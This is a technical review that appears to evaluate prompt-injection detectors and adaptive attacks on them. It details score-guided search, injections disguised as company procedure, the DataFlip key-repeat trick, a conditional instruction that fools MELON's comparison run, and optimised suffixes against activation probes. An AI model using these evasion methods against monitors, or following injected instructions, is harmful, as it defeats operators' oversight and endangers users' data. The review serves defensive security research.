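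Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their figures clearly support the second claim only for PIGuard, which cut the fixed template's success rate on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Protect AI halved the rate, and PromptGuard and Model Armor barely changed it. One template is a small sample of unsophisticated attacks, but it is public, and a detector that misses it may catch few other simple attacks.

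The evidence on false alarms is indirect. The researchers state that the detectors have higher false-positive rates than other defences, but the appendix they cite instead reports the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. That share fell from 74% to 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. This loss can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because one task can involve several tool results and a single false alarm may be enough to spoil it. If a detector flagged one harmless tool result in ten, and every task needed six of them, only 53% of tasks would escape a false alarm. Completion would then fall from 74% to about 39%, so a seemingly moderate false-positive rate per tool result could produce a loss this large.

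With PromptGuard, the agent completed 72% of tasks on Gemini-2.5 Pro and did slightly better on GPT-5 Mini than without it. These results don't fit Nasr and colleagues' claim that all four detectors substantially reduce the agent's usefulness. PromptGuard seems to avoid false alarms by raising few alarms of any kind. Protect AI reduced the number of tasks completed on Gemini-2.5 Pro as much as PIGuard did but stopped far fewer attacks, so a high rate of false alarms does not guarantee much protection.

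### Human attackers

The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. They produced 123 successful injections against the detectors in what Nasr and colleagues call the strictest setting, and hundreds across all settings. The detailed results cover PromptGuard and Protect AI.

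The participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. These scenarios include other defences as well as detectors, so neither figure measures the detectors alone. The comparison also favours the humans because it counts a scenario as broken if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

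Nasr and colleagues warn that weak or repeated entries make up much of the total in an open competition, so the success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence's strength. Some of the competition's success rates were higher with a detector than without one. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Each comparison used the same task with and without the defence, so participants may have reused what they learned from one challenge in the other. The mix of participants may also have differed.

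### What a continuous score gives away

Let s(x) be the detector's score for a text x, and τ its threshold. The attacker needs a text with s(x) < τ that still makes the agent follow the injected instructions. Suppose τ is 0.5 and two rewrites of an injection score 0.99 and 0.55. The detector blocks both, but if it returns scores instead of only verdicts, the attacker can see that the second rewrite nearly passed and revise it further.

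Seeing the score can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. For example, an injection might need five separate changes before it passes, where each change lowers the score a little and one suggestion in ten supplies any given change. An attacker who sees the score can find and keep the changes one at a time, which takes about 10 attempts per change, or 50 in all. An attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell when a single change has helped, so all five have to occur in the same attempt, which happens about once in 100,000 tries.

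Nasr and colleagues likewise say that a yes-or-no score gives their own search no way to recognise a promising candidate, "essentially turning the problem into a random search". Real attackers are in a slightly better position, because a language model's suggestions are better than random and the agent's behaviour also provides feedback. Yes-or-no verdicts are also informative near the threshold, where a small change can reverse them. A continuous score is mainly useful for guiding an attacker towards the threshold from far away.

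This is the easiest form of boundary probing. Since the attacker can stop as soon as a text gets past the classifier, many of the resulting texts may score just under the threshold. A defender could lower the threshold to catch them, but the attacker can then resume the search.

### Injections that resemble office procedure

Many of the successful texts contain no obvious sign of an attack. One that passed Protect AI's detector describes a fake company policy that rescheduling a meeting also requires deleting a file. It doesn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions, and an employee could find a similar note in a real calendar. Others present the attacker's action as a confirmation step, an access log or a routine check that has to come before the user's request.

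If a real administrator and an attacker write identical notes, a detector that scores only the text must give both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Distinguishing the notes requires information from outside the text, such as whether the company has such a policy, who added the note, and whether the user's request calls for deleting anything. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector cannot flag these injections, especially out of context, without significantly raising its false-positive rate.

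They don't measure the increase, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose 2% of harmless business documents contain procedural instructions of this kind. A threshold low enough to catch the imitations would also flag most of these documents, or up to 2,000 in every 100,000. If the 100,000 included 10 attacks and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 200 would be real. An attacker who imitates ordinary procedure can therefore succeed without completely defeating the classifier, if catching the imitations would cause more false alarms than the operator can handle.

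The argument has limits because few injections will match a real company's documents word for word, and a classifier trained on that company's own notes might learn differences that a general-purpose detector misses. But the attacker could again search for wording that removes those differences.

### Combining detectors

An attack tuned to one detector can fail against another. The white-box attack on an activation probe described earlier hardly affected a separate text classifier. Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking detectors still does not solve the underlying problem, and they report that their attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails. However, they published success rates only for one defence at a time, so the size of any benefit from stacking remains unclear.

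The four results on Gemini-2.5 Pro allow a rough estimate: if success against each detector were independent, an attack would get past all four about 54% of the time (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.71). The true figure could be higher, because detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss similar texts and the attacker can use all four scores in the same search. It could also be lower, because the same text has to get past all four detectors and still work on the agent. The combined system would also block a harmless document whenever any one detector flagged it, and two of these detectors already stop the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

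### Hiding the score

A detector can avoid leaking its score by returning only a verdict. The published results don't show how much this would have weakened the search by Nasr and colleagues, because the search used both the detector's output and the agent's, and the results don't separate the two. The human participants didn't know that a detector was present and still got past it by watching the agent, which is some evidence that attacks can succeed without the score.

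In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which returns only a label, alongside detectors that return a confidence score. They used eight standard methods for attacking text classifiers. These methods rank words by their influence on the verdict, then replace or misspell the influential ones while trying to preserve the meaning. The paper uses "attack success" to mean only that the text evaded the detector.

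On 476 injections, the eight methods evaded Azure Prompt Shield, which hides its confidence score, 63% of the time on average. They evaded Protect AI's second version, which reveals its score, 68% of the time. They evaded an early version of Meta's Prompt Guard only 3% of the time, even though it also reveals its score. Comparing different products can't isolate the effect of hiding a score, but hiding it was not enough to make Azure's detector hard to evade.

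Prompt Guard did much worse against a cruder kind of attack, which alters a text's characters so that a classifier misreads it while a large language model may still understand it. Hackett and colleagues applied these alterations automatically and, on average, evaded Prompt Guard 70% of the time and Azure Prompt Shield 72% of the time. Their attack used no feedback from the detector, so hiding the score offers no protection against it.

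The 3% for word changes is also far below the later search's 94% success against PromptGuard. The detector version and the measure differ, but the attacker's freedom probably matters more. The word-level methods had to stay close to an existing injection, whereas the search could drop the original wording and invent a new pretext.

An attacker who can't see a detector's score may be able to use another detector's instead. Hackett and colleagues ranked the words of each injection with Protect AI's open detector, whose confidence they could read, and then tested the altered texts on Azure Prompt Shield. Evasion rose for seven of the eight methods, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. The largest gain was from 61% to 72%, and the eighth method lost less than a point. For jailbreaks, the improvements were only one to three more prompts out of 78, too few to mean much.

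Transfer between detectors therefore had a modest effect in this experiment, and most of the evasion was possible without it. The paper also assumes unlimited queries, which a commercial service does not have to allow. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives stronger evidence that verdicts alone can be enough for evasion. It describes an automated attack that in 2026 got past the input classifiers of two leading developers while observing only whether the classifiers blocked each query.

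Hiding the score is still worthwhile because it has little downside and removes the attacker's most convenient feedback. It mainly slows the search, and it doesn't protect a detector that the attacker can download.

### Saying less in a refusal

A system that doesn't reveal a score usually still has to tell the agent or the user that it has blocked something, and a detailed explanation can guide an attacker's next attempt. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a guardrail that approves or rejects an agent's proposed actions and replies. Because this guardrail doesn't check incoming text, the results are evidence about refusals in general, not about the four detectors.

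In their example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, and an attacker has added a line redirecting the payment to a new account. The guardrail rejects the altered payment. If the refusal is a fixed message, the attacker learns only that the payment failed, but the agent gives up and the user's rent payment stays at the old amount. If the refusal instead includes the rule that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record, and the attacker forges one.

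FORK's message identifies the previous payment and states that the user's request covers changing the amount but not the recipient. The agent can correct the payment, but the message doesn't reveal any condition that an attacker could meet with a forged document. FORK develops its plain-language rules for decisions and messages over repeated rounds against an attacker that reads every message and also improves.

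The main test gave the attacker five attempts per scenario and let it rewrite both the user's message to the agent and the results from the agent's tools. The guardrail kept a protected copy of the user's original request. The following results are for a Qwen3-Next-80B agent with a Qwen3-32B guardrail:

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
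| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Explanations under hand-written rules increased attack success by 9 points and helped with very few legitimate tasks. Some of that increase may not come from the attacker reading the explanations. On AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed and did not adapt to them, adding explanations still raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. The explanations may also have affected the agent's behaviour, or some of the difference may be chance.

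A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail model measured the effect of FORK's messages separately from its decision rules. Replacing the fixed refusal with the learned messages raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%.

With a fixed refusal, the attacker still had a 30% success rate in the main test. The attacker can see whether an action took effect, which is equivalent to seeing the guardrail's verdict. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who optimises offline against the finished guardrail might find failures that their test attacker missed.

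### Watching for repeated queries

Withholding information forces the attacker to make more attempts, and a defender who looks at those attempts together may notice a pattern. UK AISI recommends reviewing them together because a defence that examines one interaction at a time cannot recognise a long search. Its researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

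Researchers tried the same idea earlier on other machine-learning classifiers, mainly for images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, which stores past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold. One such system, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

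*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an attack that later overcame such defences. It uses rejections as feedback to learn how a defence judges similarity and probe its threshold, then chooses queries different enough to pass. This raised attack success against recent defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

Some of these defences also depend on linking related queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that they assume identifiable users who collaborate little or not at all, so an attacker with several accounts can undermine them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes analysing the whole sequence of queries, because comparing individual queries causes false alarms when harmless ones unexpectedly resemble each other.

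Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, apply sequence analysis to language models. Their system, AdvGuard, is designed to detect users trying to extract an application's confidential system prompt. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session if the two are similar enough, so related queries form clusters. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity. A small neural network then uses the connections between queries in a cluster to distinguish extraction attempts from ordinary conversations that keep returning to the same subject.

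Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attacks with five kinds of harmless traffic. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. Using the history of a session can improve detection. PromptGuard, which doesn't use it, detected about 35% of the queries from an attack called LeakAgent, while AdvGuard detected at least 94%. The researchers then let LeakAgent and another attack respond to AdvGuard's refusals. Without a defence, the two attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1%.

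These attackers adapted to the refusals but, unlike Feng's, did not specifically try to defeat the similarity measure. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might paraphrase systematically or spread queries across several identities. They expect this to make extraction slower and less efficient, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

How well the method would carry over from system-prompt extraction to the search for a prompt injection is also uncertain. AdvGuard analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 queries, but on Gemini-2.5 Pro, at least half of the successful searches against PromptGuard and Model Armor needed 22 or fewer. Before a cluster reaches 30, AdvGuard depends on a classifier that scores each query separately and that, in one test, detected only 69% of attack queries on its own. A defender could start the analysis sooner, but would then have less evidence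 to distinguish an attack from a normal conversation.

The larger difficulty with indirect injection is that an attacker can practise away from the victim's system, in a separate account or on a downloaded copy of the detector, and then plant the finished text in a web page. The victim's system may encounter it only once. AdvGuard monitors users' queries and excludes attacks that arrive only through documents or tools. Google could in principle look for such practice on Model Armor, which runs as a service, but the makers of a freely downloadable detector cannot see what happens on an attacker's own computer. The attacker still has to find wording that the agent will obey, and if the agent can't be copied, some of those attempts will have to go through a system that its operator can monitor.

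## Detectors that test whether a model has been diverted

A text classifier has trouble detecting an injection that resembles ordinary office procedure. Some detectors ignore the wording and test whether the text changes what a model does. These seem harder to evade, because an injection has to change a model's behavior to be useful to the attacker. But the attacker only needs to divert the model that does the real work, and can try to do so without changing the test's result.

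### Known-answer detection

Yohei Nakajima proposed known-answer detection on Twitter in 2022. It uses a separate language model, the detection model, and has four steps:

1. The detector generates a random string, such as seven letters, as a secret key.
2. It instructs the detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the untrusted text and runs the detection model.
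4. If the key appears in the output, the text goes on to the backend model, which performs the user's task. If the key is missing, the detector raises an alarm.

Given an ordinary film review, the detection model should repeat the key. If the review ends with an instruction to classify another sentence as positive or negative, the model may answer "negative" instead, and the missing key shows that the model followed the injected instruction. The result is yes or no, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

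Known-answer detection works only if an injection can stop the detection model from repeating the key. According to *BASIS* (2026), the method performed near chance with Qwen3 models, which repeat the key whether or not the text contains an injection, and considerably better with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo.

A model trained to resist injections still needs a detector, because it can ignore an injection during the test and follow it during the real task. Its response depends on the instruction that precedes the injection, and the test and the real task use different instructions. *DataSentinel* tested two such models, each serving as both detection model and backend. An optimised attack got past the test 99% of the time with one model and 95% with the other. About one in twenty of the texts that passed still made the same model carry out the attacker's task, and the models' scores on the user's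 task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 and from 0.70 to 0.50.

### How DataSentinel trains its detection model

DataSentinel makes the detection model more gullible on purpose. Its developers fine-tuned a model to drop the key whenever the text contains an injected instruction and to repeat it otherwise. They describe the training as a game between the detector and an attacker who adapts to it:

min over g { average of max over x [ −ℓ(k, g(d‖x)) − α ℓ(y, f(u‖x)) ] + β × average of ℓ(k, g(d‖c)) }.

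Here g is the detection model, f is the backend model, and ‖ joins two texts. The detector's instruction d contains the key k, and u is the instruction for the user's task. c is a clean text, and x is the text controlled by the attacker, who wants the backend to output y. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired output.

In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches for a text that makes the detection model repeat the key and the backend produce y, and α sets the balance between these aims. In the outer minimisation, the defender changes g so that the key becomes unlikely after an attack and likely after a clean text, and β sets the weight on avoiding false alarms.

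The formula covers every possible text, but training used a much narrower set because the developers optimised only a short string, placed between a harmless text and a plainly worded injected instruction, to keep the computation manageable. They used GCG to find the string, updated the detection model, and repeated this for three rounds. All the training tasks were summaries of news text. The simulated attacker knew the key, which makes it stronger than a real one in that respect, but it never wrote a coherent new instruction designed to evade the test.

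The developers then tested the detector on seven tasks, including spam detection, sentiment analysis and summarisation, using each as both the user's task and the injected task. Across nine existing attacks, it missed at most 7% of injections for any combination of tasks, and usually none. It flagged at most 1% of clean texts.

DataSentinel was also tested against three adaptive attacks, all with sentiment analysis as the injected task. One hand-written attack told the model to repeat the designated text if asked to, and otherwise to follow the attacker's instruction. Another told the model to complete both the original instruction and the injected one. DataSentinel detected both attacks every time. The third attack optimised the whole text, using random substitute keys because the attacker would not know the real one. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these texts when the user's task was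 not sentiment analysis. A version trained without the simulated attacker missed 16% to 43%, so including that attacker in training improved detection of this attack.

However, the optimised attack was fairly weak. It ran for 50 steps, whereas Nasr and colleagues say GCG usually runs for 500, even for a short suffix.

When the user's task was also sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of the optimised texts. In that case the attacker doesn't need a new instruction, because a misleading review can produce the wrong answer to the existing one. DataSentinel's developers acknowledge this limit and suggest that a detector could also check the quality of the text.

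Requests for confidential information can also be hard to detect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), the released DataSentinel detector caught only 38.3% of queries designed to extract a system prompt. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the detector and these queries, which may not try to replace the model's task. In its developers' own tests, DataSentinel had caught every example of one optimised attack with the same aim, so detection seems to depend on how the request is made.

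The low false-positive rate may not carry over to ordinary documents either. The clean texts were items such as reviews, text messages and news sentences, which seldom contain instructions. The developers warn that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, which are common in emails and manuals.

### DataFlip

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that the problem lies in known-answer detection itself. The detector's instruction, the key and the attacker's text are all in the same prompt. The method relies on the detection model following the attacker's text and therefore leaving the key out of its output. But the attacker can also instruct the model to repeat the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the model can copy it from the prompt.

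Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model follows the detector's instruction despite an injection, and ε₂ the probability that it follows the injected instruction. An ordinary injection passes only in the first case. If the injected instruction also leads to the key, it passes in both cases, so the miss rate becomes

ε₁ + ε₂.

Suppose the model follows the detector's instruction 2% of the time (ε₁) and the injected instruction 95% of the time (ε₂). The detector misses 2% of ordinary injections but 97% of those that ask for the key, because the model outputs the key whichever instruction it follows. Training the model to follow injected instructions more often lowers ε₁ by raising ε₂, which doesn't help against injections that ask for the key. If the model always follows one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 and the detector misses all of these injections.

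Choudhary and colleagues' attack, DataFlip, is a hand-written instruction to repeat a key and stop if the model has been asked to repeat one, and otherwise to perform the attacker's task. The attack needs no optimisation and no access to either model's parameters, but it does use knowledge of the wording of the detector's instruction.

They first checked that the detection model was obeying the attacker. They generated 500 random keys and added an instruction to repeat the key followed by a specific word the detector had not asked for. DataSentinel's released model produced both 94.8% of the time.

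In the main experiment, they injected each of the same seven tasks into the other six, giving 600 attack texts per injected task. They ran every text through DataSentinel and four backend models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The scores below measure how well Claude performed the injected task, with a zero for any text the detector caught. These scores are not quite attack success rates, because a model that attempts the injected task but gets it wrong also loses points.

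| Injected task | Attacks detected | Claude's score with the detector | Claude's score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Duplicate sentence detection | 11.8% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| Natural language inference | 12.7% | 74.2% | 85.3% |
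| Summarisation | 53.5% | 14.4% | 35.8% |

The lowest detection rate is 1.5% in the paper's text, slightly above the figure in its results table. The detector made little difference to the attack on six of the seven tasks. Summarisation is the exception, probably because DataSentinel's training used summarisation tasks. Catching 53.5% of attacks while flagging almost no clean texts is much better than chance, although Choudhary and colleagues call that rate hardly better. It is still a poor result for a detector that had missed almost nothing in its developers' tests.

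The original Mistral model missed only 5% to 12% of DataFlip texts, but mainly because it flagged almost everything, including 79% to 100% of clean texts. Comparing it with the fine-tuned model, which missed 47% to 99% of DataFlip texts, is therefore a misleading basis for their claim that the fine-tuning made detection worse.

DataSentinel's developers had already tried a conditional instruction and caught it every time. DataFlip uses the same idea with different wording, which shows that one failed attack reveals little about a defence. A separate classifier might catch DataFlip, because its attack texts contain no harmless material and openly describe the detector's instruction, but the experiments don't test that combination.

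### Other attacks on DataSentinel

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to write text to put in front of the input, scoring each attempt and updating the model's parameters to favour what worked. They aimed to make the backend model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, and the reverse. The attack passed the detector in every case, and the backend model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as with no defence.

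The text that Nasr and colleagues published redefines the task as spam detection and presents the sentiment of the message as one clue to the answer. It contains no request for the key. They don't trace how the detection model processed the text, but the model probably followed the detector's instruction in the normal way. If so, their attack exploits ε₁ and DataFlip exploits ε₂, and a fix for one attack would not necessarily stop the other.

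Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) report another case in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, where an optimised attack defeated DataSentinel 100% of the time. They note that such attacks require more access than hand-written ones, but consider that access realistic because detectors are often fixed and attackers can query them repeatedly.

### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's request, but after a successful injection it depends mainly on the text the agent has retrieved. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the request replaced by a neutral task, such as summarising the retrieved content and carrying out any instructions in it. If both runs make similar tool calls, the calls probably came from the retrieved text.

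Suppose a user asks an agent to check tomorrow's meetings, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. In the normal run, the agent may check the meetings and then prepare the email. In the second run, the agent isn't asked to check meetings but may still prepare the email. MELON compares the two email calls before the agent sends anything and raises an alarm if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Since the second run may reach the malicious step earlier, MELON stores every tool call from that run and compares each new call in the normal run with all of them. The extra run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

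On AgentDojo, with four fixed attacks, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24% on GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.3% on Llama-3.3-70B. Without any attack, MELON lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 80% to 68%. It flagged 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks. A warning is reasonable in these cases, but the agent still failed to do what the user had explicitly asked for.

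MELON can detect only attacks that work through tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed and found that 73% achieved their aim through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had in the normal run but called a tool to fetch it again in the second run, so the tool calls from the two runs did not match.

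The paper's subtitle describes MELON as a provable defence, on the basis of an extension that averages the results of many neutral tasks. If μ is the expected similarity between the two runs during an attack, θ the threshold and n the number of neutral tasks, the paper bounds the miss rate by

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²), provided that μ > θ.

With 100 neutral tasks, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But the condition assumes that attacks make the two runs similar, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent. If the attacker pushes μ below θ, the bound no longer applies, and averaging over more neutral tasks makes a miss more likely.

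Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the runs differ. Using Llama-3.3-70B, their search reached a 76% attack success rate without information about how MELON works, and 95% with full knowledge of the paper and code. The search soon found a conditional instruction that told any system summarising the text to disregard the malicious part. The normal run then made the malicious call, but the second run did not. Participants in their human competition produced another 69 successful injections against MELON.

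### What secrecy adds

The attack on MELON succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker knew the detector's design and in 76% when the attacker didn't. The attacker didn't need to know why an attempt had failed, because the search could try each candidate on the defended agent and keep those that worked. Secrecy is therefore weak protection against attackers who can keep trying, though an attacker with only one attempt would probably do much worse without knowing the design.

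DataSentinel assumes that the attacker knows the design but not the key. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the key is easy to replace. There are about 8 billion possible keys of seven capital letters, so guessing one is impractical. The weakness is that the detection model has the key while it processes the attacker's text and, unlike an encryption program, may follow instructions in that text. Known-answer detection depends on this possibility. Using a new key for every document wouldn't help, since DataFlip worked on hundreds of different keys.

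MELON's neutral task is also easy to replace. Zhu and colleagues tried a reworded summary, sentiment analysis, grammar checking and translation, and the success rate of a fixed attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. Choosing among such tasks at random might defeat an injection written to detect a summary task. But the attacker could instead make the injection depend on the user's likely request. Someone who plants text in a calendar entry, for example, can expect many requests about meetings. The defender could make the neutral task resemble the user's, but harmless runs would then produce similar tool calls too, which would increase false alarms.

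### Repairs and replacements

Choudhary and colleagues consider three ways to improve known-answer detection and expect none of them to help much. They support this view with arguments rather than experiments.

One defense is to train the detection model on attacks like DataFlip. This could stop known versions, but the same condition can be worded in many ways, and the model would have to obey injected instructions in general while refusing those that lead it to return the key. Another is to hide the wording of the detector's instruction, but an attacker could still distinguish the test from the real task because the test has a fixed answer that doesn't depend on the data.

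The remaining option is to test every part of a text separately, hoping that one contains the malicious instruction without the condition that disguises it. The time this takes grows quickly with the length of the text. A document of 100 sentences has 5,050 continuous passages of one or more sentences, and at the 1.6 seconds per check that DataSentinel's developers measured, testing them one after another would take over two hours. Testing only single sentences would be much faster, but an attacker could spread the instruction over several.

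Datta and colleagues propose replacing the detection model with one that doesn't follow instructions. Their system, SONAR, uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. It compares each sentence of a document with the user's request and with neighbouring sentences, then removes those that don't fit, along with closely related ones. This keeps the rest of the document available, whereas a detector that blocks whole documents would discard a 50-page report because of one bad sentence. An attacker can't order SONAR's model to repeat a key, but can still look for wording that changes its scores.

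Datta and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on standard attacks. They also ran an adaptive test, using GCG, a gradient-based attack, to target the scores. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models and recommend methods that rewrite the text. An injection that poses as a necessary step in the user's task, like the fake company policy that got past Protect AI's detector, would probably be a harder test for SONAR, because it is written to fit the request.

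## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

DataSentinel and MELON both run a model on the untrusted text and examine its output. An activation probe examines the numbers the model computes while producing that output. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds little computation. The probe also doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't simply tell it to ignore an injection. But it produces a continuous score, and an attacker with a copy of the model and the probe can calculate which changes to the text will lower that score.

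### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. In 2025, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed using these numbers to detect "task drift", in which a model departs from the user's task. Their detector records a layer's activations before and after the model reads the untrusted text and subtracts one list from the other. A simple classifier then turns the difference, d, into an estimated probability that the text contains an injection:

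p = σ(w · d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that p is close to 1 for texts with an injected instruction and close to 0 for clean ones. Suppose d had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A clean text with d = (0.2, 0.5) would get p = 0.25, and an injection with d = (1.5, 0.2) would get p = 0.86. The attacker could bring the injection below 0.5 by lowering the weighted sum by a little over 1.8, without making its activations resemble those of a clean text. A real d has thousands of numbers, so there are many ways to do that.

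In *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, Jahed and Alouani (2026) attacked five of these probes at once, spread from the bottom to the top layers of two small models, Phi-3 3.8B and Llama-3 8B. Before the attack, a majority vote of the five probes on Phi-3 detected 99.7% of injections and flagged 5.7% of clean prompts. A prompt counted as injected if the retrieved text contained any second instruction, even a harmless question or one the model didn't follow.

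### One suffix against five probes

The attack appends a string of tokens, the suffix s, to a prompt x that already contains an injection. It searches for the suffix that minimises

L(s) = Σ λₗ · ℓ(pₗ(x‖s), 0),

where the sum runs over the probed layers and pₗ is the output of the probe at layer l. The loss ℓ is small when that output is close to 0, the label for clean text, and λₗ sets the weight of each layer. Jahed and Alouani first considered giving the deeper layers more weight, but equal weights worked well enough.

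Jahed and Alouani minimised this sum with a modified version of GCG, the method behind the gibberish suffixes of 2023. They traced the gradients of all five probes back through the model to the suffix to find which token swaps would lower the combined loss. The search began with one prompt and added others as the suffix succeeded, so that a single suffix would also work on prompts outside the search. The search usually needed no more than 120 rounds. They then tested the suffix on about 31,000 new prompts.

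| Probes that the attack had to fool | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 93.91% | 99.63% |
| The four above the lowest layer | 95.28% | 99.63% |
| At least three of the five | 99.79% | 99.99% |

A majority vote helps if the probes make mistakes independently. If an attack had an independent 20% chance of fooling each of five probes, it would fool a majority only about 6% of the time. A suffix optimised against all five makes their mistakes coincide. The layers are not independent even without such a suffix, because each one computes its activations from those of the layer below, so a change in the text affects them all.

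Voting also lets an attacker succeed by fooling only three probes. The defender could instead flag a prompt whenever any single probe flags it. On Phi-3, that rule would have flagged 52% of clean prompts and caught only 6% of the attacks with the suffix.

### Retraining the probes

As a defence, Jahed and Alouani generate many suffixes against the original probes, append them at random to the injected training prompts, and train new probes on the resulting activations. They tested this only on Phi-3. On ten suffixes held out of training, a majority vote of the new probes detected at least 98.8% of attacks, while the original probes had detected at most 1.6%. When all five probes had to be right, the detection rate was between 80% and 99%.

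Jahed and Alouani write that the new probes maintain performance on clean inputs, but under majority voting the false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 14.8%. The probe at the lowest layer seems responsible. After retraining, it flagged almost every clean prompt, so only two of the other four probes had to flag the same prompt to make a majority. Those four were all correct together on 73% of clean prompts, up from 68%, so leaving out the lowest probe might reverse much of the increase in false positives.

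As a shortcut, Jahed and Alouani also tried perturbing the recorded activations directly instead of generating suffixes. The resulting probes flagged 82% of clean prompts under majority voting. They suggest that the perturbed activations differ too much from any a real suffix would produce.

They did attack the retrained probes directly, from several starting suffixes, and they call the probes "extremely resistant" to this. But they give no success rates, and a failed gradient search is weak evidence of robustness. DataSentinel's developers also trained against a GCG attacker, and a hand-written instruction later defeated their detector. The retrained probes have learned to recognise injections with an optimised string at the end, so an attacker might do better by rewriting the injection itself.

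### Whether the injection still works

The percentages for the five-probe attack measure how often it evaded the probes. Jahed and Alouani define a successful adaptive attack as one that also preserves the effect of the injection, but they optimized the suffix only against the probes' outputs and checked the models' replies only informally. Llama-3 behaved much as it had without the suffix, completing the user's task and some of the injected ones. Phi-3 mostly ignored the user's task and wrote about keywords from the suffix. In one example, the user asked who arranged the founding of a school, and the injected task was to write code that squares a number. With the suffix added, Phi-3 digressed about MySQL, a database system, but did include a squaring function.

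They argue that an attack that only disrupts the user's task can still count as successful. This is true if the attacker's goal is disruption, but an attacker who wants the user's private mail gains nothing from a reply about databases.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, included the effect of the injection in the search. Their target was Attention Tracker, a detector that uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Attention Tracker measures whether attention has shifted from the user's instruction to an injected one. The attack minimises a sum of the form

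L = L_evade + α · L_task,

where L_evade is small when the detector classifies the text as clean, L_task is small when the model gives the reply that the attacker wants, and α sets the balance.

Optimising only the text between the harmless data and the injected instruction made Attention Tracker miss 66% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on another. Every attack that evaded the detector also produced the reply the attacker wanted. Optimising the injected instruction as well raised the miss rate on the first benchmark to 96%, apparently because the altered text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction. The tests were small, with 50 attacks on one benchmark and 25 on the other, and used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

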